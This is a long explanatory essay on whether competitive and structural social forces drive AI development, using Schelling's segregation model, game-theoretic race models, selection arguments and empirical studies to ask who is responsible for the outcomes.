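# Do social forces beyond anyone's control drive AI, and who is then responsible for the results?

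## What does it mean for a social force to operate above individual intention?

Social scientists speak of a social force when people feel a pressure on their conduct that no one person exerts. Inflation, fashion and arms races are the usual examples. Each consists only of what people do, yet few participants chose the result or could stop it alone. Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) say competition puts them in this position, leaving them no choice but to carry on. Some writers go further and argue that nobody controls the course of technology. If either group is right, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the outcome, because people ordinarily blame someone for doing something they could have chosen not to do.

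To make the claim testable, we can define a *structural force* as a pressure that arises from how many actors' choices interact, and that would persist if different individuals held the same positions. An actor may be a person, a company or a government. The definition doesn't require a hidden planner or a collective mind. The best-known demonstration of this uses only a row of typewriter symbols.

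### Schelling's row

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) asked how much of the racial separation in American cities could come from individual choices alone, without organised exclusion. He lined up 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order, each representing a resident on a long street. A resident's neighbourhood is the four nearest residents on either side, and everyone is content if at least half of those neighbours are of their own kind. Discontented residents take turns, from left to right, moving to the nearest spot between two others that meets this condition, without trying to foresee what anyone else will do.

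At the start 26 of the 70 are discontented. The first to move is the star second from the left, which has one star among its five neighbours (residents near the end of the row have fewer than eight). It passes six residents and stops where two of the four neighbours on each side are stars. The move also changes the neighbourhood it left and the one it joined, and as the moves add up some residents who were content cease to be. After one round there are eight new discontents. After a second round there are none. The random order at the start consisted of 39 short runs, the longest of them five zeros. With a plus sign for each star, the two rounds left the row like this:

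```
round 1  00000000++++0+++++++++0000++000+0+0+++0+++++++++0000000000000000++++++
round 2  00000000+++++++++++++++0000000000+++++++++++++++0000000000000000++++++
```

The residents end up in six solid blocks of about twelve. On average, 81.5 per cent of their neighbours are now like themselves, though they had asked for only half. Thirty of the seventy have no neighbour of the other kind. Yet a mixed row would also have satisfied everybody, since alternating stars and zeros, either singly or in pairs, gives each resident half. The row would stay segregated even if residents wanted two or three neighbours of the other kind but refused to be outnumbered, because they would move towards the edge of their own block and never cross it.

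Schelling got nearly the same result on a 13-by-16 board with 138 counters and the other squares empty. The average share of like neighbours rose from 53 to about 83 per cent for the zeros and from 46 to about 80 per cent for the stars. Researchers have since run dozens of variants on computers, but Hayes (2013) notes that for years they could prove little about the model mathematically and could not establish whether the residents always settle down.

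Schelling's row shows that segregation can arise without anyone intending it, but it is not a history of any actual city. Schelling left out organised exclusion and the sorting of rich from poor, and he allowed that both might be of greater social concern than the mechanism he modelled. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an admiring note on his work, goes further and denies that the model has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Schelling himself thought the processes feed one another. Separation by income might make people conscious of colour, and individual choices could then complete the segregation. Still, with any structural explanation, a model in which nobody intends an outcome does not establish that nobody intended it in a particular case.

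### Unintended, robust, enforced

Someone who puts an outcome down to "the system" may be making any of three claims, and people slide easily from one to another.

The mildest meaning is that nobody intended the outcome. Evidence for this has to come from what people wanted and expected, as far as their letters, minutes, testimony and other choices reveal it. The outcome itself is poor evidence because, as Schelling warned, observers usually cannot infer individual motives from an aggregate pattern. A city can be sharply divided even if its residents are not bigots, and someone may have arranged a result that everyone deplores. People can also foresee an outcome without intending it. A commuter who drives at rush hour doesn't want to lengthen the jam but knows that one more car will.

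A second claim is that the outcome was *robust to replacement*, meaning that it would have come about with other people in the same positions. This is the claim in the definition of a structural force. We can't directly observe what would have happened with other people, so the best substitutes are natural reruns, such as when a leader left and a successor with other views took over, or when separate groups faced the same situation without contact. Schelling could rerun his row at will, and other random sequences gave him between five and eight blocks, most often six. On the board, changing the order of moves altered the particular map a great deal but its general character only slightly.

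So the verdict depends on how finely one describes the outcome. Separation was robust in Schelling's experiments, but the location of any one block depended on the order in which residents happened to move. This is a small case of *path dependence*, in which early and sometimes accidental events fix which of several possible outcomes a society gets. The verdict also depends on who the replacements are. Every resident in the row wants at least half of their neighbors to be like them. If the replacements did not care whom they lived beside, no one would move. Anyone who claims that "others would have done the same" therefore needs to say which others, and how alike they are.

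People often make the even stronger claim that the outcome was *enforced*, meaning that the group punishes or displaces anyone who deviates. Nothing enforces the outcome in Schelling's row, since a star that stayed among zeros would lose only its own contentment. Competing firms may lose more by deviating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Under selection, organisations that follow a winning practice survive and spread while the rest shrink. Showing enforcement requires evidence of what actual deviators lost and whether someone else took their place. A firm that suffers for holding back may still change the result, but if a rival takes its place at once, it may have changed little except its own position.

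Reports of fear are not adequate evidence here. Schelling observed that fear of sanctions can coerce people whether or not the fear is justified, so a whole industry could in principle obey a penalty that nobody has ever suffered. Enforcement alone also doesn't show whether people intend the outcome. For example, property owners who agree to exclude a group and ostracise any owner who breaks the agreement are enforcing an outcome they fully intend.

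### From Ferguson to Hayek

The idea is much older than Schelling. Adam Ferguson, a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Adam Smith gave the idea its most famous image in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where an "invisible hand" leads a merchant who seeks only his own gain to benefit society without intending to. Schelling, who wrote of an "unseen hand", offered no assurance that the results would be good. Depressions, bank failures and market crashes also arise from the choices of many people, even though there is no general wish for lower incomes.

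At the end of the nineteenth century the French sociologist Émile Durkheim drew a stronger conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* quotes his rule that the cause of a social fact lies "among the social facts preceding it", and not in the states of individual minds. A sociologist following this rule would explain a suicide rate by other features of the society, such as its religion or its family life. Durkheim's German contemporary Max Weber took the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber accepted everyday talk of states and companies making plans or suffering losses, but held that sociologists must treat such bodies as the results of what particular persons do, because only individuals act for reasons that an observer can understand. This view is called *methodological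 individualism*. Its opponents, the *methodological holists*, think that social science needs explanations in terms of institutions, cultures and structures.

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, shows that an individualist about explanation can take unplanned order very seriously. His illustration was a path in the woods. One person pushes through where the undergrowth is thinnest and leaves it slightly thinner, so the next person tends to go the same way, and in time there is a path that nobody planned. Each walker decided every step. Hayek thought that one must still know what the walkers took themselves to be doing, partly in order to understand why people persist in a course of action that is not producing what they intended. (Different walkers would also have made a path, though perhaps not this one.)

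Structural forces would be mysterious if nations or societies had causal powers of their own that overrode those of their members. Commentators often ascribe this view to Comte, Hegel and Marx. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it has very few adherents today, because most philosophers accept that facts about individuals, sometimes together with facts about material objects, fix the social facts. A football club, for example, cannot turn into a golf club unless some people change their beliefs or their relations to one another. But facts about individuals can fix a social fact that none of them intends. The positions of the stars and zeros completely fix the pattern of blocks, though no resident has that pattern in mind. Some philosophers argue that a well-organised company can be an agent with its own purposes, but structural forces do not depend on this being true, since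 a housing market, for example, has no board of directors in which a purpose could form.

### Coleman's diagram, and a test for structure

In the 1980s the American sociologist James Coleman drew a diagram showing how one social condition leads to another. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, reconstructs it as four points joined by arrows. The first arrow runs down from a social condition to individuals' values, beliefs and opportunities. The second runs across to what they do, and the third runs back up to a new social condition. In Ylikoski's example, a parliament changes the law on parental leave. This changes workers' opportunities to look after small children, which in turn changes the hours they work in a year. The upward arrow would then lead from those hours to, say, the supply of labour in the whole economy.

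Coleman cared most about that upward arrow because he thought sociologists neglected it. Weber had argued that Protestant doctrine gave believers certain values, that these values led them to conduct their economic lives differently, and that their conduct helped to bring about capitalism. Coleman complained that Weber said almost nothing about how the conduct of so many separate people combined into an economic system. The combined result is seldom a simple sum of what individuals want. Residents in Schelling's row demand only that half their neighbors be like them, but their interaction produces a row where four-fifths are. The row also shows why the diagram works as a loop, since the blocks that form in one round are the conditions that residents face in the next.

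The actors at the lower level need not be persons. Coleman placed corporate bodies there when it suited the investigation, while recognising that other research would have to ask whether such a body really acts as one. An analyst can therefore treat AI companies as the actors and the industry as the larger scale, but this sets aside disputes inside each company. Filling in the diagram's four points does not yet explain anything, since each arrow is a causal claim that needs its own evidence. *Explanation in Sociology and Coleman’s Diagram* (2026) repeatedly stresses the need to keep the diagram separate from theory and explanation.

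Individualists can still object that if individuals fix every social fact, then individuals seem to be the only causes, and talk of structures looks like shorthand. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, proposed a way to reconcile individualism with holism. They grant that political phenomena result from individual attitudes and behaviour, but argue that some social regularities are robust to changes in the underlying individual facts and therefore call for an explanation at the social level. An individualist explanation can serve for regularities that are not robust in this way.

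A record of every move by every resident of the row would be true and complete, but it would misleadingly suggest that the blocks depended on those particular moves, when a different sequence would also have produced blocks. If one rich resident had bought a stretch of the street and let it only to stars, a good explanation would have to include that landlord. An individualist may fairly reply that "residents who insist on half" are still individuals, only anonymous ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that individualists and their opponents often talk past each other on this point because they disagree over whether things like roles and norms count as social or individual. That general dispute about what society consists of matters less than a factual question about each case, which is how much the result would change if the people involved were different. For AI, the answer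 may well differ between the existence of large language models and the decision to release a particular one in a particular month.

### Senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" is about as ambiguous as "system". Suppose the brakes of a delivery van fail and the van knocks down a garden wall. The driver is *causally responsible*, because driving the van helped cause the damage. If the driver had no way of knowing about the defect, nobody should *blame* the driver. In some legal systems, the owner of the van must still pay for the wall. This is *liability*, a legal duty that does not always require fault. Somebody also ought to inspect the rest of the fleet. This is a *forward-looking responsibility*, a duty to prevent or repair something whether or not one is to blame for it. Blame and the duty to compensate are backward-looking, because they concern what has already happened.

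Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The *control condition* requires that it was up to the person whether to act. The *knowledge condition* requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what would probably follow. Both go back to Aristotle, who treated force and ignorance in the *Nicomachean Ethics* as the two things that make an act involuntary. He also saw that control is usually a matter of degree. In his example, a captain throws cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship. The captain would not do this in fair weather but still chooses to do it, and Aristotle judged the act closer to voluntary. An executive who pleads that competition left no choice will usually resemble this captain more than a man carried off by the wind. In that case the executive did have a choice, and the dispute is over whether the alternative was bad enough to justify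 or excuse it.

Enforcement is thus the structural claim that bears on control, and it weakens blame only as far as the penalty for deviating is real and heavy. The fact that an outcome was unintended excuses people less than is often supposed, because the knowledge condition depends on what they foresaw or should have foreseen. A resident in Schelling's first round could plead ignorance of where the moves were leading, unless they had read Schelling. Robustness to replacement means that someone else was ready to do the same thing, which doesn't change a person's control or knowledge. It bears at most on how much difference the act made.

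Forward-looking responsibility does not require either condition. In one version of his row, Schelling made the minority small and limited how far anyone could travel. Residents who could find no satisfactory place within reach settled for three like neighbours out of eight. Everyone ended up with the neighbourhood they had originally wanted, and with a shorter move than if all had been free to go anywhere. The residents could not have reached that result by each looking for the best available spot. A town council that could set the limit might have a duty to do so, even though it had not caused the moves and was not to blame for them.

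## How can competition produce an outcome that no competitor wants?

Schelling's residents could lose little by staying put, but a company that holds back while its rivals continue may lose customers, staff and investors. This pressure can leave an industry, even one with only two companies, with a result that every company in it dislikes. Social scientists call this a *collective action problem*, in which each actor's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than another they could have reached together.

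### Two companies, two games

Suppose two companies are preparing rival products, and each can either test carefully or rush to market. The table shows their profits, with company A's first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A doesn't know what B will do, but rushing earns A more either way. If B is careful, A earns 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 1 by rushing and nothing by being careful. The same is true for B, so both rush and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing is *dominant*, meaning it earns more whatever the other side does. The result is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing course alone. Talking would not help much, because even if both companies promised to be careful,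 each could earn 4 instead of 3 by breaking its promise while the other kept its own.

Now suppose customers are wary of untested products, so that a lone rusher earns only 2. If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful too and 2 by rushing. If B rushes, A still does better to rush. Mutual care and mutual rushing are now both equilibria, and A's best choice depends on how far it trusts B. Let *p* be the probability that B will be careful. A earns 3*p* on average by being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, by rushing, so care is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. The companies may still both rush, but only because each fears that the other will, and reassurance can be enough to prevent it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for care and 3*p* + 1 for rushing, so A does better to rush however much it trusts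 B.

People who describe AI as an arms race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this explicit in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which presents and rejects the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could do most mental work at least as well as capable people). According to that case, each side should race whatever the other does. Whether that is right depends largely on how one accounts for a disaster that would hurt everybody.

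One answer is that the prospect of such a disaster doesn't change competitors' decisions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race to build AGI if they fear a rival will get there first, however large the catastrophe might be. If a rival is going to build the dangerous system anyway, a player faces the danger whether or not it builds one too, so only the advantage of being first affects its decision.

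We can check this by adding a shared danger to the first table of the two-company game. Suppose that if either company rushes, or both do, each suffers an expected loss of *L*. If B is certain to rush, A loses *L* whatever it does, so the loss cancels out and A still prefers to rush. If B is certain to be careful, A suffers the loss only by rushing, and gets 4 − *L* instead of the 3 it would get by being careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A does better on average by being careful whenever *p* is greater than 1/*L*. That threshold is one in two when *L* is 2 and one in ten when *L* is 10. So a larger shared danger makes mutual care easier to sustain, except where each side is nearly certain that the other will rush.

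Some recent models reach similar conclusions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their result as showing that low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. All of this assumes that the players agree about the danger. If they disagree, one company that thinks the danger is low can start a race among others that are worried about it. For example, if A puts *L* at 10 and B puts it at a half, B will rush, and A, knowing this, will rush as well.

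The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that A's choice doesn't affect B's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the first table, rushing gives A 1 more than care does for any given probability that B is careful, but a fall in that probability reduces A's expected payoff by three times the size of the fall. A would therefore do better to be careful if rushing would lower the probability by more than about 33 percentage points. A's rushing can't influence B if the two companies decide once and in secret, but companies and governments watch one another for years.

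Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the point to the United States and China. They describe an American conviction that a race is already under way, which President Trump expressed as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who race because they think China will do so regardless may cause China to race. But a foreign government's intentions are hard to read, and China's could change.

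AI development probably contains both games. When a company cuts two weeks of testing to release before a rival, most of the resulting harm is small or falls on outsiders, so *L* is low for the company and the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation fairly well. If the danger is that humans lose control of AI, executives and their families would share it, so the game is closer to assurance, provided the executives believe in the danger.

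### A race with more than two teams

A real company can be more or less careful, and it usually has several rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each then picks a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losing teams' precautions don't affect the outcome. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a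 rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s*, while letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
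- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if μ/(*en*) is above 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half and five teams on one fifth. A team with more rivals is less careful because it is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making a win more dangerous.

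If each team knows only its own capability, a team of capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. The weakest teams therefore take the greatest risks, although the most capable team still wins. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins again, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster to stay ahead.

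The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = ½ | 5 teams, *e* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, with the one exception that they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. With μ at 4 and *e* at a half, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

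Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh find, by contrast, that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The difference probably comes from timing. Armstrong and colleagues have every team choose once, so a team can only use information to judge how much risk it must take. In a race that goes on for years, companies can also use information to check whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace, and they may need to know this before they will slow down themselves.

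The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity or μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving everyone a payoff of zero in a disaster assumes that the disaster affects all firms equally. The model also assumes that the race has a single winner and that precautions always slow a team down. In the model, teams choose complete safety without any agreement when enmity is low enough or when ability matters enough.

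### Selection, where nobody needs to calculate

The players in these models work out their best replies, but an industry could reach the same outcome even if nobody in it worked out anything. The American economist Armen Alchian argued this in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He thought managers face too much uncertainty to know which choice will maximise profit, but economists can still predict what successful firms will look like, because firms that make losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road it was could predict where travellers would soon be found, without knowing how they chose.

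This is selection, which requires some way for successful practices to persist and spread. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described one in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that firms run largely on routines, such as settled ways of setting prices or deciding which research to fund. Profitable firms keep their routines as they grow, while struggling firms look for new ones and often copy the leaders. A founder who releases products early out of impatience may therefore prosper as much as one who does so as a deliberate strategy. Interviews with the founders whose firms survived would reveal various motives, but none would explain why early release had become normal.

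Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has extended this reasoning to whole societies in a theory he calls *military-economic adaptationism*. Historians who reject the idea that technology drives history say that technology only opens a door. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one uses it to gain an advantage, the others come under pressure to adopt it, and those that don't may lose their resources to the group that did. This could explain how a practice spreads even when it makes most people worse off. Dafoe's example is farming, which probably lowered the health and welfare of the median person for a long time.

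The theory applies only when the technology confers a real advantage, the groups compete closely enough for that advantage to hurt those without it, and the pressure has enough time to work. Above all, it describes large-scale patterns. Dafoe accepts that historians who look closely at one invention find people with rival visions, dead ends and decisions that could have gone otherwise. But he thinks they were wrong to use such findings to dismiss claims about long-run trends.

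The conditions hold only in part for AI. Alchian's example has thousands of travellers, whereas there are few *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, and they have competed for only a few years. Selection can still work quickly, because investors and researchers can leave a slow company long before it goes bankrupt. Selection is also hard to distinguish from calculation, because executives who expect delay to hurt their company in the market will hurry in advance.

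Many people who work on AI know these arguments from "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for a civilisation that destroys its own people. Alexander used it for any system that all its members hate but cannot leave.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out all the profit. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then a farmer named Steve switches his filter off and earns $999, while the rest earn $699. Others copy him, and once 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve earns $600, less than when everyone filtered. Yet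 switching his filter back on would cost him $300 a month and save him only $1.

The story combines the two mechanisms. A farmer who can work out that the filter reduces his profit will switch it off. Even if no farmer could work this out, those who happened to have no filter would make more money and could buy out the rest. Alexander thought the same process occurs whenever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Some will do so, and the others must follow or fail. In the end, their relative positions are the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed.

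Alexander also asked why the world isn't already much worse, and gave four reasons. Spare resources sometimes let less efficient ways of living survive. Physical limits stop some races, as when slaves who are worked too hard die. Companies have to please customers, and people can coordinate. He feared that new technology would weaken all four, but they affect how often competition leaves everyone worse off. In his lake example, he chose numbers that leave the farmers no way out and gave them no means of checking one another's filters. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), documented real fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, in some cases for centuries, through rules they made and policed themselves.

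### Races among structural biologists

These claims are hard to test on AI companies, because outsiders can't see how much care went into a model or know how much would have gone in without rivals. They are easier to test in science. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Whoever publishes a structure first gets much of the credit. The archive includes objective quality measures for each structure, so researchers can compare hurried and patient work on the same scale.

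In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to let a project mature. More time improves the result but also increases the risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst. In their data, structures that looked more promising beforehand did draw more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

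Important proteins could also be harder to work with, which would explain the poorer work on them. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs make them less concerned with publishing first, such as those in large consortia set up to fill out the archive. Difficulty alone should have produced the same pattern in their work, but the link between a structure's promise and hurried, poorer work was weaker among them.

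The comparison comes close to the test for a structural force, since scientists in different positions behaved differently when they faced similar projects. It is imperfect because scientists choose their jobs, and less competitive people may prefer consortia. The link was also weaker in this group but still present, so difficulty or habit may explain some of it. Clancy, who summarised the study in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concluded that prestige races don't have to produce inferior work if the incentives change.

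Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. No scientist had reason to want this, but each saved some time, and the cost fell mostly on the people who used the structures later.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), a companion study by Hill and Stein, measured how much the scientists lost when someone beat them to publication. Projects that came second were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, according to a summary from iSchools, an association of university information schools. The penalty is real, but the contest is far from winner-takes-all. Hill and Stein also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who on average guessed that they had a 27 per cent chance of being beaten. The biologists significantly overestimated both this risk and the penalty.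 Part of the pressure therefore came from exaggerated fear, which accurate information might have relieved. Nobody has comparable figures for AI executives, who could be making the same mistake or the opposite one.

### What experts think about the AI race

The broadest evidence about AI itself is expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks for the years 2025 to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after reading one another's reasons. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity. This put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

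If organisations and governments add no new precautions, the experts on average gave a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues count either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, though the financial threshold is a much lower bar. The 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6 per cent describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not about whether a catastrophe will happen. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

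These answers are weak evidence that competition makes companies careless, because the definition the experts were rating already included that claim. Their second set of answers is more informative. When asked to assume that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts against AI risks, they lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 7 per cent, one of the largest falls for any risk in the study. They would probably not have answered this way if they thought the race was beyond anyone's control. However, Saeri and colleagues note that risks with high initial ratings also had the most room to fall.

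In the companion study *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange.

### Is acceleration the only equilibrium?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes a much stronger claim than the experts. He argues that AI development has the structure of a many-player prisoner's dilemma whose only equilibrium is acceleration, and that coordination will be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. He calls the article a preliminary working paper and invites criticism. It is useful because it states assumptions that people who call the race inevitable usually leave unsaid.

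Dasdan lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: there are several independent actors; each has two options, one of which harms the others; each does better by choosing the harmful option, whatever the rest do; everyone would be better off if all refrained; and agreements are hard to enforce. Any situation that meets these conditions will end badly, because the third condition makes the harmful option dominant, and universal acceleration is then the only equilibrium. The conclusion is therefore only as strong as the evidence that acceleration really is dominant for AI companies and states. In the two-company game, it stopped being dominant as soon as a company expected its own rushing to harm it by more than the single unit it stood to gain.

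The restriction to two options also matters, because a company that must either accelerate or stop will probably accelerate. Real companies can also test for another month, release to fewer customers or hold back one capability. Armstrong and colleagues allowed for intermediate choices, and the teams in their model often settled on one.

Now suppose the two companies in the first table meet repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other rushes, after which it always rushes. A company that rushes first gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, so neither company gains by rushing as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. Economists call general results of this kind *folk theorems*. Dasdan sets them aside because they need patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions. These conditions are stricter than the theory requires. Repetition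 need not be endless if the players don't know which round will be the last, and *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the result to players who observe one another imperfectly.

Dasdan could give a better reply, which is that if the first company to build AGI would win for good, there may be no later round in which to punish it. Arguments that the race is inevitable therefore depend heavily on the belief that one breakthrough will decide it permanently, and companies that hold this belief will act on it whether or not it is true.

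Dasdan's historical evidence is mixed. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on limiting such weapons. This shows how fast two armies will adopt a weapon while they are fighting each other, but companies and states at peace have more to gain from restraint. His other main case is working hours, which he thinks competition keeps long even as productivity rises. By the figures he cites, annual hours in industrialised countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000. Most of the fall came before the 1970s, and he regards European labour rules as costly and partial overrides of competitive pressure, but hours still fell by about two fifths over a period in which firms were competing throughout.

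### When competition rewards care

Careless developers get ahead in all the models so far, but they don't always. The race model in *To regulate or not* (2019) lets unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but each may suffer its own setback and lose what it has gained. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that customers find out a product is unsafe, in which case they stop buying it.

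This can reverse the result. Suppose a market is worth 6 in each round, precautions cost 1, and a company that skips them moves twice as fast. Companies share the market in proportion to their speed. Two careful companies take 3 each and keep 2 after costs. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival takes 4, but gets nothing if customers find out. If the chance of discovery is above one half, it earns less than 2 on average, so it does better to be careful even without an agreement between the companies. Cutting corners could become more profitable again if the prize for finishing first were large enough, or if customers didn't care about the precautions.

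Restaurants in Los Angeles provide a real example. In 1998 the county introduced cards that display a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores then rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. The restaurants had competed before the cards too, but now they lost business if their kitchens were dirty. Jin and Leslie also reported fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, a finding that later researchers have disputed.

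AI companies face this kind of pressure over faults that customers can see. A business will notice if its coding assistant deletes files, and may switch to a rival's. But the business has little way to tell whether the model would help a stranger design a weapon, and little commercial reason to ask, because the victims would mostly be other people.

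## Would much the same AI have been built whoever built it?

In the models of AI races, companies decide how fast and how carefully to build, but not what to build. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, argue that nobody decides that in reality either. They predict that people will invent "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" and by much the same route, whatever they choose. If they are right, replacing everyone in the AI industry would hardly change what the industry makes.

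### The argument from the order of invention

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses, or an electric light before they could generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues call these dependencies the "tech tree" and say that people discover it rather than design it.

Inventors working independently have come up with much the same things, which suggests that people don't really design technology. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both built jet engines in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took nearly identical telephone designs to the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Whole societies seem to converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached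 Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over ten thousand years, yet they too had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, currency, tax officials and a monarch.

Barnett and colleagues think GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, fits the pattern. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

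They also claim that AI that replaces workers will eventually win out over AI that assists them. Someone has to be there to push a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots that work alone could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect the same difference in virtually every job, so they think the military and economic competition that Dafoe describes will favor AI that replaces workers. They add that bans on technologies this useful eventually fail, and that people can only hasten the outcome or wait for others to bring it about.

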